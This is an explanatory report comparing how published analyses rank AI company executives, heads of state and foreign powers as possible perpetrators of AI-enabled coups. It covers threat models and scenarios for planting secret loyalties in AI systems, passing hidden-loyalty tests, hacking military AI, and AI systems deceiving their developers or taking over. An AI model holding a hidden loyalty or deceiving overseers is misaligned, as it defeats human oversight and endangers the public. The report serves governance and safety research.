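# How Published Analyses Rank AI Company Insiders Among Those Who Might Seize Power With AI

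## The three routes to power and what it means to rank them

Advanced AI could help a small group take control of a country. Since 2023, researchers, career advisers and the heads of AI companies have published assessments of who that group might be. Some worry most about the leaders of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others worry most about presidents and generals, or a rival country. Nobody has yet seized a country this way, so the rankings can't be based on past cases. Most are reasoned judgements about who would have the means and who would dare to use them, and a few are opinion surveys.

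All of this concerns people who use AI. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals, is a separate danger with its own literature.

### Coups, ordinary and AI-enabled

Political scientists disagree about who can commit a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared earlier definitions and found seven sources that count only the armed forces as perpetrators and four that also include civilian groups or even mercenaries. Their own definition falls between these, covering illegal and overt attempts by any elite inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. In their data set, which they still update, a coup counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

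The chief executive of a private AI company is not part of any state apparatus, so if one overthrew a government, this data set would exclude the event even though newspapers would call it a coup. The historical record therefore gives some idea of how often officers and ministers try to take power, but almost no information about how often company executives do.

In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their own power, usually step by step, by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, discussed the idea in an August 2025 interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast. His best example was Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, although there was no obvious day when it changed. Davidson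 also said that mature democracies have resisted executive coups less well than military ones, and he gave Hungary as a recent example of backsliding.

He treats "self-coup" as another name for the same thing. Scholars who count self-coups define them more narrowly. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 between 1950 and 2022, all rapid and illegal, and treats gradual takeovers separately. Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times about the South Korean president's attempt of December 2024, counted 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945, excluding legal changes that followed constitutional procedure. Such lists may include only part of a slow takeover like Venezuela's, which is the pattern many writers on AI have in mind. This report uses "executive coup" in the broader sense, which includes gradual takeovers.

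In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state, relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Under this definition, the group may start inside or outside the state.

### Insiders, officials and foreign powers

The insider route is one that people could take if their advantage comes from their position inside a frontier AI project, above all its executives. A frontier AI project is a private or state-run organisation that develops the most capable AI systems. For example, a chief executive who has replaced the company's staff with obedient AI systems and owns a large fleet of robots might order the robots to build an army of drones when the government moves to break up the company.

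In the state-led route, the people seizing power already hold public authority in the country concerned, as head of state, officials or officers. For example, a president might insist that the army's new autonomous weapons obey the commander-in-chief personally, and then use them to close the legislature.

In the foreign route, either a state that leads in AI might dominate other countries, or one country might use AI to subvert another from within. In the second case, for example, a foreign intelligence service might break into a developer's network and plant a hidden allegiance in software that the target country's army later buys.

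The head of a state-run AI project is hard to classify. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) includes a short story in which the US government puts all frontier AI development under a Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, has them build secret loyalties into military hardware, and surrounds the White House with robots. Reeves is both a public official and an archetypal insider, so a reader who sorted people by job title could put his coup in either category.

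This report classifies a coup by where the person's advantage comes from. Reeves wins because he controls how the AI is made, so his is an insider coup. A president who orders the same project to hand over its best systems gets them through public authority, so that is a state-led coup even though the AI systems are the same. The rule will not settle every case (an AI executive who wins an election has both kinds of advantage), but it prevents insiders from being reclassified as state officials just because AI development is nationalised.

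### Why AI changes the problem

Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect to happen. Davidson's account on AXRP follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in arguing that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each wants to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled, which is why they have traditionally captured the radio station. A tenth of the army can carry out a coup if the other nine-tenths have no safe way to find out what their comrades think.

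The same dependence on other people can undo a coup afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because discontent had spread through the parts of society it needed to run the country. In the United States, he says, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so they would probably not help a president break the law. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

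Sufficiently capable AI could do the jobs of the people whose cooperation large undertakings have required. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates how many people that can be with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. With an AI workforce, a few people could attempt something on that scale without persuading anyone else that it was a good idea. Davidson argues that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for that person to seize power.

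Three terms from the Forethought report recur throughout the debate:

- Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group, above law and institution.
- Secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden service to one person or group while it appears to serve its users or institution.
- Exclusive access is control by a few people of AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else has.

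Exclusive access could come from an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The first project to reach that point might leave the others far behind.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three conditions required AI systems much more advanced than those available then, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments and armies to install such systems. Any ranking depends heavily on how close each requirement now is to being met.

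### What a ranking can compare

A writer who calls one route "the biggest risk" may mean any of five things: the chance that somebody tries it, the chance that the attempt works, the harm that follows a success (severity), how few people already work on prevention (neglectedness), or how much such work would achieve (tractability). The first two together make up likelihood.

For ordinary coups, the first two are easy to separate. Using an existing data set, Timoneda reports in a paper on failed coups that about half of all attempts since 1946 did not unseat the incumbent. Nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships, so that figure is a doubtful guide to a country like the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

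How severe a seizure of power is depends on what the winners do next. 80,000 Hours distinguishes the capture of one institution, even a powerful government, from extreme power concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. They might reach that position through a coup, wealth or control of information. A seizure of power in the country with the best AI could be a big step towards that outcome, while one elsewhere might remain a national disaster.

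An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on which quantity is compared. A route's expected harm is the chance that someone attempts it, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success on some agreed scale.

| Route | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of a successful seizure | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
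| State-led | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1 | 0.040 |
| Insider | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 5 | 0.060 |
| Foreign | 10% | 10% | 1% | 3 | 0.030 |

In the table, insiders are the least likely to attempt to seize power but the most likely to succeed if they try. They rank a distant second on overall likelihood and first on expected harm, so two analysts who agreed on every figure could still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which measure they used. The ranking by expected harm also depends on how harmful an insider coup is assumed to be. If that harm were 3 instead of 5, its expected harm would drop to 0.036 and the state-led route would rank first again. This makes the harm estimate a crux, meaning an assumption that would change the conclusion if it changed.

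In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated each risk's severity separately from its likelihood of causing catastrophic harm. Competitive racing between AI developers or states had the same mean severity as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 out of 5, but a lower estimated likelihood, 16.6% compared with 21.0%. The 95% intervals for likelihood overlap (12.0% to 21.6% for racing, 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks), so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference, but a ranking by severity alone would not show it at all.

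Neglectedness is harder to use for this purpose, because the available counts do not distinguish the routes. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-driven concentration of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names three main groups, one of which is the writer's own. Neither count shows whether company executives get less attention than heads of state. My guess is that they might, since courts and legislatures have restrained rulers for centuries but AI executives for only a short time.

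Tractability can also differ by route. A rule requiring two employees to approve access may stop an executive but not a president who can have the rule changed.

### The literature since 2023

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. They place concentration of power under malicious use and describe it as "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse such as a terrorist's use of an engineered virus. They think bottom-up misuse could lead to top-down misuse, because a government frightened of terrorists might watch everyone closely and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which might then entrench itself.

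Hendrycks and colleagues then discuss states and corporations in turn. A totalitarian state could use AI to control its population without enlisting millions of functionaries, and it could survive the death of its dictator, when such regimes have often fallen. Corporations could manipulate their customers and drown out citizens in politics. The overview does not treat company insiders as a separate danger. It describes corporations acting as a whole for profit and does not consider a chief executive turning the company's AI against the government. It also does not say whether states or corporations are more likely to misuse AI in these ways, so it is a starting point for the later rankings but not itself a ranking.

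In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, separately published essays that treat power over AI largely as a contest between democracies and authoritarian rivals.

AI company insiders became a main focus in April 2025 with the Forethought report, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Hadshar (2025) also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, which first appeared that month and was updated in December. Announcing it in *New 80k problem profile*, she called it one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. Few people write about this risk, and these two publications share an author, so their agreement should not count as two independent judgments.

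In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from September 2025, Grey and Segerie moved concentration of power from misuse to "systemic" risks, which they define as threats that no single actor intended. They write that power may gather in companies or in states, and that ordinary people lose control in either case. This change from the 2023 overview matters because if nobody intends the outcome, there is no culprit to rank, and the question of how insiders compare with presidents barely arises.

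The expert study of June 2026 includes "power centralization" among its risks, a category that covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, the unfair distribution of benefits, and rising inequality. An expert who fears a coup by an AI executive and one who fears a wider gap between rich and poor would both have rated the same item.

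## Threat models: what each actor would need

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how someone could do harm, including who they are, what they would need, and why nobody would stop them. It can show that a coup is possible under stated conditions and which of those conditions matter most, but not how often people would attempt one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published the most detailed threat model of an AI-enabled coup at Forethought in April 2025. They assume AI systems that beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and labourers. They estimate that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030 if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

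They try to keep their other assumptions few. The risk is higher if a single project leads the field, but they think it is serious even with several leading projects. The argument covers autocracies as well as democracies. It also doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A plotter only has to believe that the AI is obedient. If the AI is pretending to be, the coup might still succeed, and the AI would later take power from the plotter.

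### The three risk factors

Developers already train AI systems to follow instructions, so making a system loyal to one person takes no great technical skill. But a leader would need enough authority to decide whose instructions come first.

Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default. Armies and governments would face a lot of scrutiny, and many people would want their AI systems to put the law first. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient staff, even when they aren't thinking about a coup, and some have the power to insist on obedience. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do instead. Laws, orders, professional norms and ordinary morality often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal. The military AI of early 2025 followed instructions and left legal questions to its human operators.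 A general might well prefer to keep it that way, since a drone that can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a legal one by mistake. There would be less time to debate these questions during a war or under the threat of one.

On AXRP, Davidson said he thought the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces. But its drafters did not have robots in mind, and he wasn't confident that the text would rule out a robot army that obeyed only the president.

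Building a secret loyalty into a model takes much more skill. When the Forethought report came out, researchers had already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed anyone trying it on a prominent model. The report argues that both obstacles will shrink, because more capable AI could hide a loyalty better and few humans will be watching once AI systems do most of the research.

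A system loyal to the chief executive could then help build its successor and give it the same loyalty. The army might later buy a system descended from it, and procurement officers would run their tests long after the loyalty was introduced. Davidson and his co-authors accept that detection will improve too, and that a secret loyalty may turn out to be no harder to find than to create. But they worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and too little access to its models and training data.

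Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry has installed any AI. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading project and government centralisation could leave fewer projects at the frontier. Inside those projects, managers would keep the most dangerous capabilities away from most employees, and AI would replace the researchers who currently need access for their work. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security. At the time of Forethought's report, companies did not have to publish what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not even know how far behind they were.

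A single national AI project would narrow access further, and the report advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks. Davidson was a little more favourable in the interview. He said the companies faced so few constraints in 2025 that a very carefully designed national project could improve on the status quo, though several regulated projects would probably be better still.

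Each risk factor also makes the others easier to obtain. An executive with openly obedient AI researchers can order them to build hidden loyalties into the next model, and a private company can adopt obedient AI internally without anyone's permission. A president with exclusive access to the best AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and later whether those systems would go along with a coup. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. If a widely used model works better for one person than for everyone else, thousands of users may wrongly think they have the same tool as that person.

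Some factors are more useful alone than others. Davidson told AXRP that openly loyal AI throughout the army would be enough for a head of state, because the plan is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser. He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough. Its most natural use would be to work out how to put loyal AI into the army. It would suffice alone only if superintelligent AI could design overwhelming weapons that a few automated factories could produce.

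### The paths to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, then examines how AI could help with conventional coups.

If an army's autonomous weapons have a flawed command structure that gives one leader's orders too much weight, that leader could order a coup. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand for obedience can look legitimate. The coup might involve little violence. In the interview, Davidson imagined a president who ignores one check on his power after another and has drones send protesters home, which human soldiers might have refused to do. People would gradually realise that nothing could stop him.

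Secret loyalties would let someone outside the chain of command do the same. The weapons would pass their tests and operate normally until the hidden principal gave an order. This path is most worrying where one project is far ahead of the rest, because that project could become both the main supplier of AI for weapons development and the only organisation competent to check that AI.

Hacking does not require the weapons to be disloyal beforehand, but it does require an advantage in cyber offence large enough to disable many systems and take over others at once. That seems implausible against an army with varied equipment. It is more plausible if one project's AI designed most of the equipment in a hurry and reused the same software, because a few weaknesses would then be present almost everywhere.

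Unlike these three paths, building a new force quickly and in secret does not require an army that has already handed much of its fighting to AI. At present, a private army takes many people and a long time to assemble, and the state would notice. If AI could design the weapons and robots could make them, there would be no workers who could reveal the project. A head of state or senior officer might misuse procurement to build a personal guard, while an executive might convert ordinary factories and general-purpose robots to military use. This path has the greatest technological requirements of the four, since it assumes that one project's AI can do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

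AI could also make conventional coups and executive coups more likely even without autonomous weapons. Mass job losses and disputes over new issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights, could indirectly raise the risk by causing the sort of turmoil in which coups are more common. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, much as governments rich in natural resources are often less accountable.

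Other effects would help an incumbent directly. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a president enforce minor laws only against opponents. AI could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain the people in power, such as electoral commissions. Military plotters would benefit if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, because whoever controlled it could use it to tell those officers that the coup had already succeeded.

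### How small a force can win

A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point to past coups that succeeded with a few battalions, where these could stop other forces from intervening. They conclude that a partly automated army would already be dangerous.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found the premise hard to believe because two-thirds of an army ought to beat one-third. Davidson agreed that it would if the two-thirds all knew they were on the same side, but said that plotters work to keep them unsure. He described one tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters summon the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait. Nobody wants to be the first to object, and each officer takes the others' silence for support.

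This explains how a small force can win, but not how often it does. The two men also mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who started marching towards Moscow and then gave up. About half of all recorded coup attempts fail, so nobody can say how likely a few battalions are to succeed without counting the failures of similar forces as well as the successes.

It is also unclear how far this reasoning applies to machines. Robots need not share the soldiers' fear or their uncertainty about one another. How the uncommitted robots act in a crisis depends on how their designers told them to handle conflicting orders. If they were told to do nothing, a small disloyal fraction of the army might win more easily than any human battalion. If they were trained to defend the elected government and given a secure way to check with one another, the small fraction should lose. Davidson's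 claim about a loyal tenth assumes that the rest do nothing, and governments still have time to choose a different default.

### Which path suits which actor

The paths suit some people much better than others. In the table below, entries in plain type follow the Forethought report, and entries in italics are inferences from what each path requires.

| Path | Must the army already use AI weapons? | AI executive | Head of state | Officer | Foreign adversary |
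|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Yes | *No, outside the chain of command* | Yes, as commander-in-chief | Yes, if senior | *No, outside the chain of command* |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Yes | Yes, the likeliest beneficiary | Possible | *Possible* | Possible |
| Hacking of military AI | Yes | Yes, with a large cyber lead | Yes, with exclusive access | *Yes, with exclusive access* | *Yes, with a large cyber lead* |
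| Rapid secret build-out | No | Yes, with a near monopoly on AI | Yes, through procurement | Yes, through procurement | *Unlikely, closer to an invasion* |
| AI-assisted military coup | No | Possible, by deceiving the army | *Usually the target* | Yes | *Only by backing local officers* |
| AI-assisted backsliding | No | *Only as an ally* | Yes | *Only as an ally* | *Only as a backer* |

A head of state has the path with the fewest new requirements. Leaders already dismantle checks on their power without AI, and every improvement in surveillance or persuasion would help them do it a little faster. A company executive's own paths to power require much more. Either the army must automate and fail to notice a hidden loyalty or weakness in its AI systems, or the company must become so dominant in AI and industry that it can arm itself. If the threat model is right about the requirements, AI-assisted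 backsliding could start years before a company coup becomes feasible. The danger from executives could still be larger once it arrives.

Forethought's report names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials together as the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Project leaders come first in that list, but nothing in the text indicates that the order is a ranking, and the leader of a state-run project would be a public official anyway. The report also names executives and senior government officials together as those who might gain exclusive access within a project.

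Davidson and his co-authors write that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, especially once they have replaced their staff with obedient AI, though officials, senior employees or foreign adversaries might also be responsible for them. In the passage on computer security, they consider insiders, above all senior executives, the most significant threat both for inserting secret loyalties and for getting hold of models without guardrails, meaning models that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests.

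Executives rank high on secret loyalties partly because they control how their companies build AI. Nobody else on the list has that control without first breaking in or issuing an order. Executives also have more need for secrecy. A president can argue openly that the army's AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and may win the argument. The chief executive of a private company can't make that case for himself, so he would have to hide the AI's loyalty to him, while a president usually wouldn't. It would therefore be a mistake to read the ranking on secret loyalties as a ranking of the overall threat each actor poses.

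The report covers foreign adversaries only briefly. Apart from the chance that they plant a loyalty of their own, they matter mostly because fear of them pushes armies to automate quickly and governments to centralise AI development. The report also includes the possibility that whoever seized the country with the best AI might go on to control the rest of the world. Its focus is on small groups that take over their own country, and a hostile state starts outside nearly all the institutions that those takeovers depend on, so the brief coverage doesn't imply that the foreign route is unlikely.

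The defences differ by actor because each actor needs different things. Forethought recommends dividing command of military AI among several people, which would obstruct a head of state or a general, and buying it from several AI projects, which would obstruct an executive. Government oversight of weapons research would make a private build-out harder but would do less against a president who controls the overseers. The report also argues that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance, so modest safeguards might prevent most attempts. That is a guess about frequency, which the threat model can't support, but it seems reasonable because it requires only that some plotters be less determined than others.

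### Two shorter treatments

In the same month, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report about the most advanced AI systems that companies use internally before selling them, or instead of selling them. Its main addition to the threat model is that outsiders could miss an intelligence explosion. The report argues that the explosion could come almost entirely from better software, in which case people watching for new data centres and large chip purchases would see nothing unusual.

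Stix and her co-authors use a calculation to illustrate how much AI researchers could speed up progress. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so after twelve months a given level of performance needs only a third as much computing power. Suppose a company's AI researchers raise that to ninefold. After *t* years the gain is 9^*t*, which equals a normal year's threefold gain when *t* = ½, or six months. Stix and her co-authors describe this as a tripling of the rate of progress, but the speed has only doubled. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold gain per year, and the company would match a normal year's progress in four months. The ninefold figure is only an assumption, and a company that was merely twice as fast would not be in a position to overthrow anyone, but the danger comes if each generation of AI speeds up the next.

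Stix and colleagues list three kinds of coup actor: the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, and people with rogue access. Their example is a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the next model. They say this might begin innocently and drift toward a coup. They also describe an unplanned transfer of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for strategic advice until the real decisions happen there.

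Heads of state have no category of their own in this list because the report is about what happens inside companies. Their absence doesn't imply that executives are more dangerous than presidents. The report also isn't an independent check on Forethought, because it cites Davidson, Finnveden and their co-author for its coup mechanisms, and they thank Girish Sastry, who helped write the report, for comments.

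The other short treatment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), covers about ten "grand challenges" that very fast technological progress might bring, from new weapons to the legal status of AI systems. One of them is concentration of power. The paper names three groups who might take control of an automated army: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build it, and those already in power. It does not rank them, and it refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more.

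The paper does give a better reason to include foreign adversaries in the table. A successful cyberattack on an automated army would give the attacker its weapons, whereas a bombing raid can only destroy them. The paper also suggests that a secret build-out would not have to take up much room, estimating that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Making billions of batteries and explosive charges without anyone noticing would be harder than storing the drones.

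The paper's most distinctive point is that a country or company could gain power without a coup. Suppose economies grow at an accelerating rate, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and one country or company is a single unit of time ahead of the others. Its economy is then larger by a factor of e^(2*t*+1), which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. The leader's advantage keeps growing without it having to attack anyone. This happens only because growth is accelerating; with ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

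### What stands in the way of a company coup

In an August 2025 interview with AXRP, Davidson described serious obstacles to a coup by an AI company, as well as one advantage. A company has exclusive access to its own best models from the start, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get such access. But history offers few precedents. American companies have arranged coups in poor countries, as in the "banana republics", but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to seize power. Weapons have needed soldiers, who would probably refuse, and armies buy from several manufacturers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and in a very concentrated AI industry, a company could act without conspiring with others.

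An executive would still have to keep an AI's secret loyalty hidden for a long time. Someone might test an old model with a better method years later, or an employee might look through the training records. Davidson thought it would be very hard to get away with a secret loyalty using the AI of 2025. He suggested that even through most of an intelligence explosion, a plotter who asked for an honest assessment might be told he would probably get caught. A president who makes the same demands openly has much less to fear from discovery.

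Filan suggested that fear of an AI takeover might also deter a plotter. A company that can build an AI with a hidden loyalty knows that an AI can hide its loyalty, so it ought to wonder whether the system is secretly serving itself. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not risk it on a plan with a 5% chance of starting an AI takeover. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have good tests of its own, and if it was already willing to sell the model, adding a loyalty to the boss might not make it feel much less safe. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the company's AI into the army before a rival supplier did, and that anyone seriously worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to rush it.

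The most direct doubt about the Forethought report is whether a company could use its model to gain control of the army's weapons. Davidson did not expect the armed forces to give a general-purpose model, such as a future GPT-7, direct control of their drones. They would use specialised systems, perhaps hundreds of them, each running different equipment and interacting in complicated ways. A company that wanted control would have to use its model to help design these systems so that the finished weapons still obeyed the plotters. Military contractors would be reviewing the designs, with human engineers or other AI, and the army would be on guard against foreign spies inside the AI companies. Davidson said he did not know whether this could be done, and that it might prove impossible.

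This weakens the original argument most at the step where a loyalty has to pass from the company's models into military systems. It is fairly easy to see how a loyalty could pass from one model to the next when the same company trains both and has replaced its researchers with AI, but much harder to see how it would get into a missile battery that a second firm builds and a third tests. Given what Davidson says about small forces, the plotters might not need to control every system, but they would need ones close enough to the capital and capable enough to stop the rest from responding.

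A second AI supplier would make this even harder. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could operate each military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. A loyalty hidden in one of the AIs would then achieve little unless the other company was part of the plot or its AI was also compromised. This requires two suppliers of similar ability, and an intelligence explosion at one company might leave the army without a comparable second supplier.

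A company that made its own weapons would not have to rely on other people's hardware. But it would need factories, raw materials and a very large number of robots, and it would have to acquire them in a country whose government could still send in inspectors.

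## Written scenarios: who ends up in control

A written scenario follows one plotter or group, in order, through the steps that a threat model lists, and adds dates, rivals and a government that reacts. The four scenarios below can be compared by who gains control, what position they gain it from, how large their lead in AI is, and what the government does meanwhile.

### Four stories

Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves, the head of a US national AI project, is the shortest. It begins in 2030, when Reeves has no plan to seize power. As the project approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at almost everything, he starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. His AI adviser, which only he can use, proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. By then the project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the loyalty.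 Reeves acts when the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power.

80,000 Hours tells a slower story about a company called Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which matter more than the seats.

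In 2032 the president proposes to block Apex's merger with another developer, Paradox AI. The combined company would have 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 executives of the two companies could take over the council openly, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions. 80,000 Hours calls the story very stylised and says events could go many other ways.

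The longest scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to October 2027, when its managers must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be deceiving them. In the "race" ending they do, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending humans stay in control, which raises the question of which humans hold that control.

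By that October the White House is worried about the AI and thinks the company is becoming too powerful. It sets up a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the five next-best American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

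A few of the people now in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but nobody tries it, because some don't want to and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The researchers have also switched to a kind of AI whose reasoning people can read, which makes it much harder for the AI to hide a loyalty. The committee then adopts rules that make a plot harder still. The full committee, which includes five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve changes to the AI's instructions. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI. Both parties get the same access to the AI for the 2028 election, which the vice president wins.

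Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't settle who rules after that. The committee must eventually give up its power or use it to end democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. Their short summary of *AI 2027* nevertheless labels this ending a committee "takeover". Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox go further in their Effective Altruism Forum introduction to the team's next scenario, saying that *AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The full text of *AI 2027* allows for a third possibility, in which a divided committee loses control of the AI to Congress and eventually to the public.

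*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), published by the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, uses the same company and timeline as that scenario. Its chief executive ends up in control, which no chief executive does in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so in August 2027 he uses his authority inside the company to have its AI systems made secretly loyal to him. The president later creates an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access and becomes one voice among many. This hardly matters, because the AI that advises the committee is loyal to him.

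The president again closes the rival American projects. Their leaders distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on testing its AI for hidden loyalties, but the tests find nothing. After the 2028 election the chief executive becomes special adviser to a president with close ties to him, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. Kastner compares him to a shogun who rules while the emperor keeps the title.

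| Scenario | Who gains control | From what position | Lead in AI | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's Reeves story | One official | Head of the national project | Too large for outsiders to check the systems | Creates the project and deploys its weapons |
| 80,000 Hours' Apex story | Executives of two companies | Seats on a joint council that runs on their AI | Months | Merges US development under the council |
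| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A committee, perhaps temporarily | Joint management of the merged project | 3–9 months over US rivals at first; level with China in December 2027, then ahead again | Joins the committee and shuts down rival projects |
| Kastner's story | One chief executive | Head of the leading company, later a presidential adviser | 3–6 months over US rivals | Sets up a committee too late, then shuts down rival projects |

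In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI researchers make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about twelve years of ordinary progress, if nothing else slowed the work down.

### Where the insider and state-led routes meet

In all four stories the US government merges the country's leading AI projects, and whoever ends up in control does so inside the merged project or next to it. The government isn't absent or asleep. It acts, often out of fear of China, and in doing so removes the domestic rivals who might have checked the winner. (Whether a single national project is wise is a separate dispute.)

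The insider and state-led routes still differ. Like Reeves, the Apex executives and Kastner's chief executive count as insiders because they win by controlling what the AI is loyal to. The committee in *AI 2027* is harder to classify because its executives got their seats through the company and the president got his through an election, but the rules prevent either side from directing the AI alone. If the committee kept power for good, that would be both an insider coup and a state-led one.

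The timing of government action also matters. The committee in Kastner's scenario is much like the one in *AI 2027*, but it arrives after the chief executive has already corrupted the AI, so it gives the chief executive cover instead of restraining him. Kastner thinks a suitably worried government could prevent this, and considerably more easily than anyone could prevent AI systems from developing bad goals of their own. He would start with early transparency about what happens inside the companies. He also thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if AI turns out to be hard to align, because the government would probably have to coordinate a slowdown and would watch the companies closely during it.

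The scenarios depend on the other branches of government not intervening. In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to do so. They also acknowledge that merging the companies would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might offer them a place in the project in return for their cooperation. Much depends on this guess about how a few very ambitious people would respond. If one of them sued and a judge froze the merger for six months, the leading company would still have rivals to check it.

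No president wins control in any of the four stories. Forethought does have a vignette, a few sentences long, in which a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. Kastner says his plotter could just as well have been the head of state in the United States or China, and a reader of his story asked for a version with the president as the plotter. The absence of winning presidents therefore reflects what these writers chose to illustrate, and is not evidence that they consider company insiders more likely to seize power.

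The four are also not independent of one another. Kastner worked with the *AI 2027* team, drew heavily on Forethought's report, and thanked Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for their comments. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile that contains the Apex story.

In these scenarios, foreign powers are mostly a reason to hurry. But once a struggle for power within one country is over, that country can go on to dominate others, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In 2030 the American and Chinese AI systems help bring about a bloodless coup in China, and many countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

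### A wider list of failures

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, sets several kinds of failure side by side. Its author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity. The post describes five overlapping families of bad outcome:

- people using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon
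- AI systems escaping human control
- a few people gaining power over a democratic country
- authoritarian countries gaining power over democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to a disaster

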